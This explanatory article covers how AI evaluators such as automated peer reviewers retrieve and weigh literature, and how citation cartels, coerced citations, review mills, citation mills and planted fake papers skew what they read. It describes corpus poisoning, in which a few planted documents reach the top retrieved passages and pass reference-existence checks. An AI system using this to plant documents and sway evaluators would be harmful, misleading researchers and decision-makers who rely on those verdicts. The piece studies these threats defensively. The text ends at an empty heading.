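# Coordinated manipulation of the literature an AI evaluator retrieves

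## How an AI evaluator finds and weighs literature

An AI evaluator is an AI system, such as an automated peer reviewer or fact-checker, that searches for literature and then gives a verdict on a claim, a paper or a research proposal. Research agents do closely related work. They search in several rounds, read what they find and write a report with sources. All of these systems depend on a retrieval corpus, which is the set of documents they can search. It may be a fixed collection, a scholarly index such as Google Scholar, or the open web. Someone who changes the corpus can change the verdict without touching the AI system. Authors and journals change it by trading citations, businesses sell citations, and anyone can post a false paper or web page. When people coordinate these changes, the result can look like scientific agreement.

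### From question to verdict

Suppose someone asks an evaluator whether a new coating doubles the life of a lithium battery, and the corpus holds 200 papers on battery coatings. A large language model (LLM), an AI that reads and produces text, first turns the question into search queries, such as "electrode coating cycle life". The system runs these against an index, a catalogue of the corpus built for fast lookup. It scores each of the 200 papers on how well it matches the queries and passes the text of the top five to the LLM, which combines them into a synthesis and gives a verdict. The verdict may be a written review or a plain yes or no. If it is a score or a decision, the system is also called an AI judge.

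Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe a system of that name which answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers. They write the process as

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

Here x is the question, D is the corpus, R is the retriever that picks out passages, G is the language model that writes the answer y, and C is the answer's citations. D appears only inside R, so in the battery example G never receives the 195 papers that R left out, and nothing in the five it does receive shows whether they are typical.

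A few false papers can therefore make up a much larger share of what the evaluator reads than of the whole corpus. Three false papers added to the 200 would be about 1.5% of the corpus, but 60% of what the evaluator reads if all three reach the top five. Whether they rank that high depends on how the system searches.

### Three ways to search

Keyword search looks for the query's words in the documents. Standard scoring formulas score a document higher when a query word occurs often in it and is rare in the corpus, so among 200 papers on coatings, "coating" adds little to a paper's score while the name of a particular compound adds a lot. A paper that uses "surface film" and "capacity retention" instead of the query's terms may not turn up at all. The search service of Semantic Scholar, a free index of scientific papers, handles long queries poorly, so OpenScholar first has a language model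 reduce the question to keywords. It then takes the top ten papers for each keyword, ranked by citation count, so a traded citation moves a paper up the list just as an honest one does.

Search by meaning uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes from pieces of text. Developers train the network to give texts with similar meanings similar lists, which can be pictured as arrows pointing in similar directions. A common measure of closeness between a query q and a document d is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. OpenScholar cuts each paper into blocks of 250 words, which yields 234 million passages, computes an embedding for each in advance, and fetches the 100 passages nearest to the question. With this method,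 "surface film" and "coating" have similar embeddings. But closeness measures similarity of subject matter, so a false report that the coating doubles battery life can be as close to the query as a true one.

The remaining method follows the citation graph, the network of papers linked by citations. A search starts from one paper, goes back to the papers it cites and forward to later papers that cite it, and repeats. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the research process, lists this among the methods of modern literature-review systems, alongside search by meaning. It can find an old paper that shares no vocabulary with the query. Its results also depend on researchers' reasons for citing papers, good or bad.

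Systems often combine search methods and then rerank the results. OpenScholar pools passages from its embedding search, its keyword search and a web search limited to academic sites, which can total a thousand passages. A second model then scores each passage together with the question, which is slower than comparing two embeddings but captures more of how the passage relates to the question. OpenScholar adjusts these scores for citation counts, so citations enter the ranking a second time. It also admits at most three passages from any one paper, which prevents one long paper from filling the list but doesn't prevent several papers by the same people from doing so.

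### Systems that judge and report

*ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer from Google, built to help authors and human reviewers. Each review costs about $1.20 and takes about ten minutes. One component summarises the submitted paper. Another identifies the paper's subfield and searches the web for related work, then looks for gaps in what it found and searches again. A "historian" component condenses the results into a chronological account of the field, and a "baseline scout" looks for competing methods missing from the paper's comparisons. Other components generate and answer questions about the paper, and a final one writes the review.

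ScholarPeer uses the retrieved literature to write its questions, both those about novelty and significance and those about technical soundness. It answers the first kind with live search and the second from the submitted paper itself. A manipulated literature could therefore affect which technical questions it asks, but would probably do more to distort its assessment of what is new, important or missing. Those are also the parts of a review where the system's handling of literature seems to help. Goyal and colleagues had another language model compare ScholarPeer's reviews with those of a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent that used the same search tool. The two were about even on technical accuracy (37.2% wins to 36.0%), but ScholarPeer won 71.9% to 14.8% on assessing significance.

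To keep out bad sources, Goyal and colleagues restrict ScholarPeer to results from leading conferences and from arXiv, a server where authors post papers before peer review. The results must also date from before the submission. This filter would reject a fake web page, but it would accept a fake paper if arXiv's moderators let it through.

The drug-discovery agent in *Medea* queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, another open index, and collects abstracts and citation counts. A language model then scores each paper for relevance and type of study before the agent writes its report.

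The language model has no fixed formula for weighing the papers it receives. It may take into account that one study tested three cells and another three hundred, or it may simply go with the majority. OpenScholar adds some discipline by having the model draft an answer, write up to three comments on it, retrieve more passages if a comment points to a gap, and rewrite the answer. The model then checks that a retrieved passage supports each claim that needs a citation. This helps prevent the model from making things up, but it doesn't test whether the passage is true. If four of the five battery papers falsely report a doubling, the claim "most studies report a doubling" passes the check.

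### Clustering, error and coordination

Suppose that the five battery papers all support the doubling and all cite one another. The pattern may be innocent. If only a dozen laboratories in the world work on this coating, they will cite each other and review each other's manuscripts because nobody else has published on it. Dense mutual citation is normal in a field that small, so calling it suspicious requires a null model, a statistical account of how many citations to expect without manipulation. Clustering that nobody arranged can still mislead an evaluator, since five papers from one small community are weaker evidence than five independent tests.

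Coordinated manipulation can take the form of a citation cartel, whose members agree to cite one another far more often than their shared subject would explain. Another form is corpus poisoning, in which someone adds or alters documents so that systems reading them reach a chosen conclusion. One person with many documents can have the same effect as a group.

Errors can also accumulate when many people independently make the same mistake. The best-measured case is the invented reference. An LLM helping to write a paper cites a nonexistent publication with a plausible title and authors, and the human author leaves it in.

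Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law) hold preprints or working papers. PubMed Central archives published biomedical papers, from which they took a 10% sample. They looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, used a language model to clean up the references they couldn't find, and tried Google Scholar for the rest. Some genuine references always fail such a search because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so they used the failure rate from before LLMs came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess.

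| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections took in 146,932 invented references in 2025. This estimate is for the whole population of papers and can't be used to tell whether a particular reference is invented.

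The pattern looks much more like scattered carelessness than a scheme. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references were untraceable rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which some, but no more than a tenth, were untraceable rose by 3.6 points. Fields with more signs of LLM-assisted writing had more invented references. I think Zhao and colleagues have the most telling evidence, which is about who gains.

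Invented references that name real researchers tend to name people who are already prominent. These researchers have, on average, 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. The papers containing the invented references come disproportionately from authors with short publication records. This differs from what a cartel would produce, since a cartel would steer credit to its own members, but averages cannot rule out small schemes.

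In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a system to check references one by one in 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. Three reviewers who examined 500 entries without seeing the system's labels put its precision at 91%, so roughly one flag in eleven is a false alarm, but nobody measured how many fabrications the system missed.

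The check by Topaz and colleagues probably missed many references to papers that don't exist. Their rate for late 2025 works out to about 0.013% of the references they checked, roughly a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive. Much of the gap may arise because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, 77% of the total, and a nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own. The higher estimate has a weakness too, since it includes the effect of anything else that made titles harder to trace after 2022.

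Some of these references may have been fabricated deliberately. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz and colleagues also saw patterns consistent with paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers. In one surgical journal, the same two core co-authors appeared on 11 papers from 2025 that together contained 15 fabricated references. The audit could not determine causes, as Practical Neurology noted, and a reference list alone rarely shows whether its author was careless or dishonest.

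Fewer invented references may now be entering the literature. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, were fake. Recent models rarely fabricated citations, though some still did. The invented references already in the literature will stay there for longer. Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references survived, and Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers the team flagged remain uncorrected.

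### A missing paper and a planted one

Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, so an invented reference can get its own entry. Tay (2025) discusses one such entry, with 43 citations and no publication behind it, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found invalid citations in 604 of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, and they warn that nonexistent works in the citation graph distort measures computed from it.

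Still, a phantom study has no text for the evaluator to embed or read, so it can do harm only through other texts that cite it. A real battery paper might state that earlier work confirmed the doubling and cite a study that does not exist. An evaluator that reads the sentence but doesn't check the reference then credits a confirmation that never took place. Looking up the reference would expose the problem.

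A planted document is one that somebody places in a corpus to mislead. It has a title, an abstract and a table of results, and any of the three search methods can bring it into the top five. Looking it up would not expose the deception, because the document exists. Once an index includes it, the title check that Zhao and colleagues ran on 111 million references would count every citation of it as genuine.

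## Citation cartels and coerced citations

Researchers had reason to manipulate citations long before any AI system ranked papers by them. Hiring committees and funders rarely have time to read everything an applicant has published, so they count papers and citations and check which journals published the papers. *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research* (Fong and Wilhite, 2017) cites a survey in which scholars ranked the number of publications as the top influence on their performance reviews, followed by the impact factors of the journals.

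A journal's impact factor for a given year measures how often papers from that year cite the journal's recent work:

impact factor = (citations this year to the journal's papers from the previous two years) / (citable papers in those two years)

If a journal has 200 citable papers in the two-year window and they receive 400 citations this year, its impact factor is 400 / 200 = 2.0. If someone arranges another 150 citations, the impact factor rises to 550 / 200 = 2.75. The same 150 citations would raise a journal ten times the size from 2.0 to only 2.075, so small journals are easier to inflate. The arranged citations must point to papers inside the window, because citations to older papers don't count toward the impact factor.

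Editors have good reasons to want a higher impact factor. Rankings affect subscriptions and prestige, as Fong and Wilhite note, and academics use impact factors to decide where to submit and who gets tenure. When one journal climbs the rankings, rivals that do nothing fall, and their editors come under pressure to use the same methods.

The economist Georg Franck described the problem in a 1999 essay in *Science*. *When journal editors coerce authors to self cite* (2012), an article on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, recounts his warning of a "shadow market" in which editors make authors add references to the journal before accepting their papers. Franck also wrote about citation cartels, which he considered the simplest way to collect citations without becoming more productive.

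### What counts as a cartel

Franck meant editors and journals that work together for mutual benefit. In *Toward the Discovery of Citation Cartels in Citation Networks*, Fister, Fister and Perc (2016) extend the idea to authors, defining a citation cartel as a group who cite each other disproportionately more than they cite other groups working on the same subject.

Because of the words "on the same subject," the dozen battery-coating laboratories don't meet the definition, however much they cite each other, if they are the only ones working on their subject. If two dozen laboratories worked on the coating, and twelve of them cited one another constantly while ignoring the other twelve, the pattern would fit the definition.

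The pattern could still be innocent. The twelve may think the others do poor work, or may not read the language the others publish in. The definition describes a pattern of citations, but the word "cartel" implies an agreement, which citation counts alone can't establish. The younger Iztok Fister (two of the three authors share the name) told Retraction Watch, a site that covers research misconduct, that the line between a cartel and a close research community is often very thin and that somebody has to read the papers before deciding. He looks for a small number of journals (often two or three), fewer different authors than a healthy field would have, and a large overlap between the journals' editors.

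According to *Citation Cartels*, an article from Enago, a company that sells services to researchers, Thomson Reuters used the term "citation stacking" instead of "cartel" to avoid accusing anyone of intent it couldn't prove. Thomson Reuters used to publish impact factors. In citation stacking, one journal sends another a concentrated stream of citations, which raises the receiving journal's impact factor.

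Arranged citations can form several patterns, most of which also occur naturally. *On Good and Bad Intentions behind Anomalous Citation Patterns among Journals* (Chakraborty, Pradhan and colleagues, 2018) searched for these patterns among 2,621 computer science journals, using papers published between 1990 and 2012. The innocent explanations below draw mostly on that paper.

| Pattern | Who cites whom | Possible innocent explanation |
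|---|---|---|
| Self-citation | Journal A cites itself | A is new, or one of very few journals in a specialised field |
| Reciprocal citation | A cites B, and B cites A | One of them publishes reviews of the other's field, or they share authors |
| One-way stacking | A cites B, and B gives little back | B is older and better known |
| Ring | A cites B, B cites C, and C cites A | One publisher runs all three in neighbouring fields |
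| Mesh | Every journal in a group cites every other | The group covers a single subject |

Self-citation takes the least effort, since an editor needs no partner. It's also the easiest to correct for. If all 150 extra citations in the earlier example come from the journal itself, subtracting the self-citations removes the gain.

If the 150 citations come from a friendly journal, subtracting self-citations doesn't remove them. Two journals that each give the other 150 citations both gain 0.75 points, but the exchange is easy to see in a table of which journals cite which. A ring of three journals is harder to see because no two of them exchange citations. A gives 150 citations to B, B gives 150 to C, and C gives 150 to A, so each journal still gains 0.75 points.

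Fister and colleagues' formal test would miss the ring. It counts the citations between two authors in each direction and flags the pair if both counts reach a threshold T:

cites(A1 → A2) ≥ T and cites(A2 → A1) ≥ T

The test also misses one-way stacking. With T set at 20, it flags a pair who cite each other 30 and 25 times, but not a pair with 60 citations in one direction and 3 in the other.

A journal can also have a high self-citation rate without manipulating citations. The *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* had the most self-citations of the journals that Chakraborty and colleagues examined. It supplied 85.7% of its own citations, and its impact factor fell almost to zero without them. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the small number of other journals that cover acoustics. Their database was also limited to computer science, so it probably missed many citations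 from acoustics papers published elsewhere. To separate arranged citations from natural ones, they check whether the impact factor jumps suddenly, then look for possible causes such as shared authors and editors.

### Journals that inflated each other

The clearest case Enago recounts involves the medical journal *Cell Transplantation*. Another journal, *Medical Science Monitor*, published a review article with 490 references, 445 of them to papers in *Cell Transplantation*. All of those papers were from 2008 and 2009, the two years that count towards a 2010 impact factor. Three of the review's four authors sat on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*, whose impact factor had grown strongly between 2006 and 2010.

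In the example journal with 200 citable papers, 445 citations from a single review would raise the impact factor from 2.0 to about 4.2. The case came to light in 2012, when The Scholarly Kitchen described unusual citation patterns among four journals, including these two. The review's references fall in exactly the years that count toward the impact factor, and most of the authors had a stake in the journal they cited. Clumsy scholarship could explain many references to one journal, but these two facts are much harder to explain that way.

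A Serbian study in 2013 exposed two Bosnian journals, *HealthMed* and *Technics Technologies Education Management*, whose citations came largely from themselves and from each other. The study found that the cited work often had no bearing on the citing paper, and that these citations had counted toward both journals' impact factors. The researchers suspected several Bosnian authors of helping to keep the exchange going. According to Enago, the evidence included the content of the papers as well as the citation counts, which makes the charge stronger than one based on counts alone.

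Chakraborty and colleagues mention an example found by the researcher Petr Heneberg, in which three physics journals from one Romanian publisher regularly cited each other in large numbers. These citations were frequent one and two years after a paper appeared and almost absent in the year of publication. The impact factor counts citations from those same two years, but papers generally need some time to attract citations, so the timing is suspicious only if citations to these journals from elsewhere followed a different pattern.

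In 2017, two European soil-science journals, *Soil* and *Solid Earth*, faced allegations of a citation cartel. An editor of both stepped down and also left a third journal, *Land Degradation & Development*, whose impact factor had risen considerably over the previous few years. The resignation doesn't prove the allegation, but someone with posts at several journals is well placed to move citations between them, and Fister watches for this kind of overlap between editors.

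Cartels on this scale seem to be rare. Fister called the problem statistically negligible, though he gave Retraction Watch no count to support this. Thomson Reuters' list of banned journals reached a record 66 in 2013, but that was still well under 1% of the roughly 10,500 journals the company assessed, and many of the 66 were banned for citing themselves too much. Fister's judgment and the list both depend on what people have noticed, so they would miss a careful ring.

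### Editors who ask for citations

In coercive citation, an editor or reviewer presses authors to add citations that the work doesn't need. An editor can do this without a partner journal, because every author waiting for a decision has a reason to comply. A London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2012) quotes an editor of the journal *Leukemia* who wrote to an author whose paper was close to acceptance, "You cite Leukemia once in 42 references," and then asked for more references to the journal.

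Some requests for citations are reasonable, so researchers who want to measure coercion need a strict definition. In the first large survey of the practice (2012), Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong counted a request as coercive only if the editor didn't say that the manuscript failed to credit earlier work, suggested no particular articles, authors or body of research, and gave no guidance except to cite the editor's own journal. *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking* lists these three conditions. The *Leukemia* request, as quoted, meets all three.

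As a new PhD, Fong submitted papers to two reputable journals, and the editors of both asked him to add citations to their journals for no reason. He told the University of Alabama in Huntsville, where he and Wilhite worked, that he complied and resolved to study the practice once he had tenure. He and Wilhite later emailed a 20-question survey to 50,000 researchers in business and the social sciences.

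The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations* reports on an analysis of 6,672 responses from economics, sociology, psychology and business. Of the respondents, 40% knew of coercive citation and one in five had experienced it. Respondents named 175 of 832 journals as coercive. Most people who received a request complied and only 11% refused, although editors had asked 28% of the recipients to add five or more citations.

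Masip (2012) reports in *Coercive citations in academic journals* that 86% of respondents thought coercion inappropriate, yet 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal known for it.

The objections to these figures are mostly about memory. The survey asked people to recall events from the previous five years, and they could have confused two journals with similar titles or mistaken a fair request for a coercive one. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen's article estimated that 52 of the listed journals had only one accuser each. An employee of the Academy of Management, which publishes some of the listed journals, said that the editors he had contacted were shocked to see them there, and wanted emails as proof. Phil Davis, who wrote the article, agreed that the bottom of the list might consist of such errors. But he found it suspicious that scores of authors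 had independently named the same journal, and that seems right. The evidence against the journals at the top of the list is stronger than the evidence for the overall rate of one in five.

Fong and Wilhite's 2017 study covers 18 disciplines, including medicine, engineering and the natural sciences. They sent surveys to more than 110,000 academics at American universities in four waves and received about 12,000 responses, a rate of 10.5%. On the main question about coercion, 14.1% of respondents said an editor had asked them for citations to the editor's journal "for reasons that were not based on content".

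The answers from business and the social sciences date from the 2010 wave, which also supplied the data for the 2012 paper, so this isn't an independent check on the earlier figure. If a fifth of those respondents had experienced coercion, the rate in the newly surveyed fields was probably below 14%. The low response rate adds some uncertainty, because people who have had a bad experience with an editor have more reason to respond.

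Differences between groups suggest that editors choose their targets. Assistant professors had about 40% higher odds of being coerced than full professors, and associate professors about 20% higher. Junior academics need publications for tenure and are less likely to complain. Each additional co-author lowered the odds by about 9%, which Fong and Wilhite had predicted, reasoning that an editor who pressures a large team creates more witnesses. The odds in marketing were almost four times the average across disciplines, compared with less than a third of the average in physics and about a fifth in mathematics.

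Respondents were more likely to name highly ranked journals as coercive, even when the analysis covered only the top 30 in each discipline. Fong and Wilhite had expected low-ranked journals to coerce more, because a few extra citations can move them up several places and they have little reputation to lose. Editors may find the step from good to very good especially tempting, or years of coercion may have raised the highly ranked journals' positions. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right. In either case, an AI evaluator that relies only on well-ranked journals, much as ScholarPeer restricts its searches to leading venues, would get little protection against coerced citations.

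Coercion also affects papers whose authors never receive a request, so no editor has to write an incriminating letter. More than 40% of respondents in the wider survey agreed that they would probably add unneeded citations before submitting to a journal with a reputation for demanding them. Respondents who had experienced coercion, or only knew about it, were more inclined to do so.

Editors can use the same power on behalf of a cartel. Fong and Wilhite describe small groups of editors who recommend that authors cite articles from one another's journals. Wilhite told Davis that the 2012 survey had found no sign of cartels and that self-citation would be much easier to organise. But the survey was not well suited to finding cartels, because it asked about requests for citations to the editor's own journal.

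### Reviewers who ask for citations

Reviewers can also use their power over authors to get citations for themselves. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* mentions a survey of 220 researchers from the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, in which 22.7% had received reviews that asked for unnecessary references to the reviewer's work.

Wren, Valencia and Kelso (2019), in *Reviewer-coerced citation*, describe an extreme case at the journal *Bioinformatics*. They looked into one reviewer's recent reports and found that every one asked for added citations, 35 on average. About 90% were to the reviewer's own papers, and the rest were to papers that cited the reviewer extensively and had the reviewer's name in the title. The wording strongly suggested that the reviewer's recommendation to accept or reject depended on the citations. The journal banned the reviewer, who could give no satisfactory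 justification.

Readers of a published article usually cannot tell that a citation was coerced. In *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, Barnett and Rodgers (2025) found a rare exception in a 2024 article, whose authors wrote that they were citing thirteen references at the reviewers' strong request, "although they are completely irrelevant to the present work".

It isn't misconduct in itself for a reviewer to ask for a citation to their own work. Editors choose reviewers because they have published on the subject, so a reviewer may well have written an important paper that the manuscript overlooks. Barnett and Rodgers tried to find out how often reviewers ask for other reasons. They studied more than 37,000 reviews from four journals that publish every version of an article along with its reviews. About 6% of the reviews included a citation to the reviewer's own articles.

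They then picked out 441 first-round reviews in which the reviewer suggested citing their own work and the article had not yet cited it. Of these reviewers, 92% approved the article when the second version added a citation to their work, compared with 76% when it didn't.

That gap suggests that reviewers trade approval for citations, but it could also reflect how authors respond to reviews. Authors who ignore a fair request for a citation may also ignore fair criticism of their statistics, which would give the reviewer a proper reason to withhold approval. Barnett and Rodgers didn't plan this analysis in advance or match the two groups of articles. Three quarters of the reviewers who didn't get a citation still approved the article, which counts against the most cynical view of reviewers.

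Another of their comparisons is harder to dismiss. Reviewers who suggested other people's articles were more likely to reject the manuscript than reviewers who didn't, as one would expect if they thought it had missed important work. Reviewers who suggested their own articles were not more likely to reject it, but tended to withhold full approval and ask for changes. Barnett and Rodgers suggest that these reviewers may have wanted to give the authors a chance to add the citation, which a rejection would have made less likely.

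### A review mill in gynaecological oncology

A reviewer who keeps asking for citations to the same person, especially themselves, will eventually attract attention. A group can make the pattern harder to notice by spreading the requests among its members. A review mill is a network of reviewers who reuse stock reports to obtain citations. The best-documented one worked in gynaecological oncology, the treatment of cancers of the female reproductive system.

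In their preprint *Gaming the peer review system*, Oviedo-García, Aquarius and Bishop (2026) report that they started from a single published review, which they found by chance. The reviewer gave praise general enough for almost any manuscript, such as "Methodology is accurate and conclusions are supported by the data analysis", and asked the manuscript's authors to cite papers listed by PubMed number. The three researchers searched Google for other reviews with the same phrases, measured how similar the texts were, and listed the citations that the reviewers had suggested.

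The preprint identifies 195 review reports on 170 articles that shared the stock text. Of these reports, 186 asked for citations to articles by a member of the network. Of the 170 articles, 142 gained some or all of the suggested citations. Nine reviewers had each contributed at least five reports. Five members of the network had editorial roles, and the preprint identifies four who had acted as editors on articles in the set, so they could influence who reviewed a paper as well as what the review asked for.

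Retraction Watch's *Review mill in Italy targeting ob-gyn journals, researchers allege* reports that the articles appeared between February 2019 and July 2025. There are probably more, because most journals don't publish their reviews and a Google search can find only the published ones. The citations may be the smaller harm, because many of the articles had implications for treating patients, and a review made up of stock phrases gives no sign that anyone examined the evidence.

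Stock phrases don't prove collusion, because busy reviewers reuse their own templates and some phrases circulate widely. A study presented at the Peer Review Congress found that roughly 0.5% to 1.3% of the review reports it compared were highly similar to another report, with a cosine similarity above 0.75 after common words were removed. Different reviewers sometimes used the same generic passages. The case for a mill therefore depends much more on the requests for citations.

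Oviedo-García and colleagues first searched for reports containing the stock text, and then looked at what those reports asked for. They found that 95% asked for citations to members of one network. If the phrases had been just a popular template, only some of the reports would have asked for citations, and the beneficiaries would have been scattered across the field.

To test the defence that these reviewers were experts in a small field recommending relevant work, Oviedo-García and colleagues examined 59 reports by other reviewers of the same articles. These other reviewers had read the same manuscripts and could have noticed any serious gaps in the references, but the stock text and the citation requests were rare in their reports.

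Stock text was rare in the other reports partly because of the method, since a second report with the same phrases would have been placed in the suspect set. The rarity of citation requests in those reports is stronger evidence. It doesn't quite rule out the defence, because the other reviewers may have had fewer relevant papers of their own to suggest. But a reviewer who has found a real gap in a manuscript would normally say what is missing, and the suspect reports combined their requests with text that could have applied to any manuscript.

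Similar networks seem to exist in other fields. Chemistry World reported on at least 85 similar reviews with coercive citation requests in journals published by MDPI. Oviedo-García had also uncovered these, after reading one suspect report. Richardson (2025) describes recycled reviews in oncology that asked for citations to one researcher. At first he thought an unusually lazy or self-promoting reviewer had written them. But a colleague of that researcher had signed some of them, and a colleague has much less to gain from such requests unless the two have some arrangement. Nobody knows how common review mills are, and Young and McDonnell (2026) acknowledge in *High-quality peer review saves lives*, a commentary from Oxford University Press, that this is hard to establish.

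### Forced citations in honest papers

When a journal retracts the review that cited *Cell Transplantation* 445 times, or an index drops it, all 445 citations can go with it. The same is true of citations bought from a paper mill. Coerced citations are harder to remove because they appear in legitimate papers. The 142 articles in the gynaecological study are presumably mostly real research by people who wanted to publish it and did as a reviewer asked. Removing those articles would remove the citations but also destroy useful evidence.

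Suppose a member of a review mill has a paper with 100 citations. Authors chose to cite it 40 times, another 40 citations came from requests by the mill, and the remaining 20 came from fabricated papers. An index that removes every fabricated paper brings the count down to 80, twice the number that authors chose to give it. OpenScholar, which uses citation counts when it ranks papers, would still treat the 40 requested citations as a sign of quality. To remove them, someone would have to go through the genuine papers and decide which references the authors would have included anyway. The best evidence is in the reviews, which most journals keep confidential, and when authors add citations in advance to please an editor, there is no request to find.

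Coerced citations also look more legitimate in the citation graph than a cartel's do. Cartel members cite each other, so their papers form a dense cluster. The authors who added citations the review mill demanded mostly had no reason to collude with it, and they got a publication in return rather than a citation, so a test for mutual citation would miss them. An evaluator that follows the graph would find a paper cited by many separate research groups, much like widely respected work.

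## Papers and citations for sale

Editors and reviewers can coerce citations only because they have power over authors who want to publish. People who write the citing papers themselves don't need anyone's cooperation if an index counts unreviewed papers, as Google Scholar does. It gathers documents from across the web with little checking, and researchers have shown several times how easily false ones get in.

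### Fake papers in Google Scholar

*The Google Scholar Experiment* (2014) describes an early test at the University of Granada in Spain. Emilio Delgado López-Cózar, Nicolás Robinson-García and Daniel Torres-Salinas invented a researcher and put six fake papers under that name on a university website. Each paper cited the same 129 publications by the team's own research group. Once Google Scholar had indexed the papers, the group had 774 more citations.

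Spreading citations evenly like this efficiently raises an author's h-index, the largest number h such that h of the author's papers have at least h citations each. A researcher whose 12 papers have five citations each has an h-index of 5. Three fake documents that each cite all 12 papers would bring every paper to eight citations and the h-index to 8. If all 36 of those citations went to a single paper, the h-index would stay at 5.

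Chatbots have made such papers much quicker to write. In *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics*, Smarsly (2026) reports a new test on Google Scholar that used documents written with an LLM's help. No journal had reviewed the documents, and their references concentrated on one target author. After Google Scholar indexed them, the target author's citation metrics rose abruptly. Citations from real readers usually accumulate more gradually, so the timing and abruptness of the rise suggest that the documents caused it. The test involved only one platform and one target, so it can't show how many people use the method.

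*From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (2025) describes a similar controlled experiment with AI-generated papers on ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers upload their work. It also reports suspicious papers that disproportionately cited one researcher.

### Fifty citations for a fictional author

Someone who doesn't want to write fake papers can buy citations instead. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, a preprint that led to a journal article in 2025, investigated whether citations are sold and why anyone would buy them. They surveyed more than 30,000 faculty members at the world's ten highest-ranked universities. Most of those who answered consider citation counts when they hire or promote people, and over 60% of that group get the numbers from Google Scholar, more than from all other sources combined.

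The team then collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and picked out five suspicious authors. They compared each with an author in the same field who had started publishing at about the same time and had similar numbers of papers and citations. The suspicious authors' citations jumped suddenly, while the matched authors' citations grew gradually. In their peak year, 96% of the suspicious authors' citations were missing from Scopus, which selects its journals more strictly, compared with 43% for the matched authors.

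The ten papers that cited one suspicious author most all cited the same 45 works. Across the five authors, 18 of the 50 papers examined listed the suspicious author's work in the bibliography without mentioning any of it in the text. One of these papers was two pages long, with a single reference in its main text and 29 citations of the suspicious author in its bibliography.

Ibrahim and colleagues measure this kind of bulk citation with a c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite the author at least n times. The five suspicious authors had values between 23 and 45. In a random sample of 900 other profiles, the highest value was 25, and most of those authors had no paper that cited them more than once. A high value can be innocent, since some Nobel laureates exceed 40 because other researchers often cite many of their papers together. But bulk citations rarely make up more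 than a tenth of the total for laureates and other highly cited scientists.

One suspicious author led the team to a company that had supplied citations. Before approaching it, they used an LLM to write 20 research articles, listed a fictional person as an author and gave that person a Google Scholar profile. They then contacted the company undercover and bought 50 citations, which cost relatively little and arrived within weeks.

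A single purchase proves that the service exists, but not how many customers it has. The nearest thing to an estimate comes from Microsoft Academic Graph, a discontinued database of over 200 million papers. Ibrahim and colleagues multiplied each scientist's c²-index by the share of their citations that came in bulk, so an author with an index of 40 and a share of 10% would score 4. They found that 485 scientists scored 5 or more, while no Nobel laureate scored above 2. Some of the 485 may be pioneers whose whole field cites them heavily, and others may have obtained their citations by coercion or through friendly editors instead of buying them. The database also left out documents posted only on ResearchGate, so it would miss many of the papers that a cheap service produces.

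### Inside a citation mill

A citation mill is a service or scheme that produces documents in order to cite chosen papers. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like one. The team came across it when a member found an article on Google Scholar under their own name that they hadn't written. The listed co-authors didn't exist at the institutions it gave. A web search led to a ResearchGate account with hundreds of papers in several fields, and its supposed owner doesn't exist outside the site. The team then found four similar accounts that shared papers with the first.

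Together the five accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers. About 1,000 of these seem to exist to boost citations. The others probably make the accounts look respectable, since many of the older ones are real papers with long author lists, apparently uploaded again so the account holder could pose as a co-author. The newer papers often consist of loosely connected bullet points, and some have figures and tables around text that makes no sense.

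Erdoğan and colleagues looked for papers with identical reference lists, because even closely related papers by honest authors normally differ in what they cite. They found 240 groups of such papers. These groups supplied 22 of one researcher's 27 ResearchGate citations and 224 of another's 436. A well-known scientist whom the paper mill happened to cite would get a much smaller share of their citations from these papers.

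The team could collect only about a quarter of the references because ResearchGate doesn't load them all at once, so lists that looked identical may have differed further down. As a check, the team ran the same search on almost 35,000 papers in high-energy physics and found 309 groups, most of them small, which is about a ninth as many per paper. The physics data are incomplete too, and they leave out citations to papers outside the collection, which makes different lists look the same, so the true difference may be larger or smaller than ninefold. The nonsensical text and invented authors are better evidence of a mill than the number of groups.

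It's harder to say who paid. Erdoğan and colleagues think the mill also cites authors who have nothing to do with it, to make the pattern look more natural. An author in one of these lists may therefore not be a customer, and the researchers caution that being in a group doesn't prove involvement.

### References that exist only in metadata

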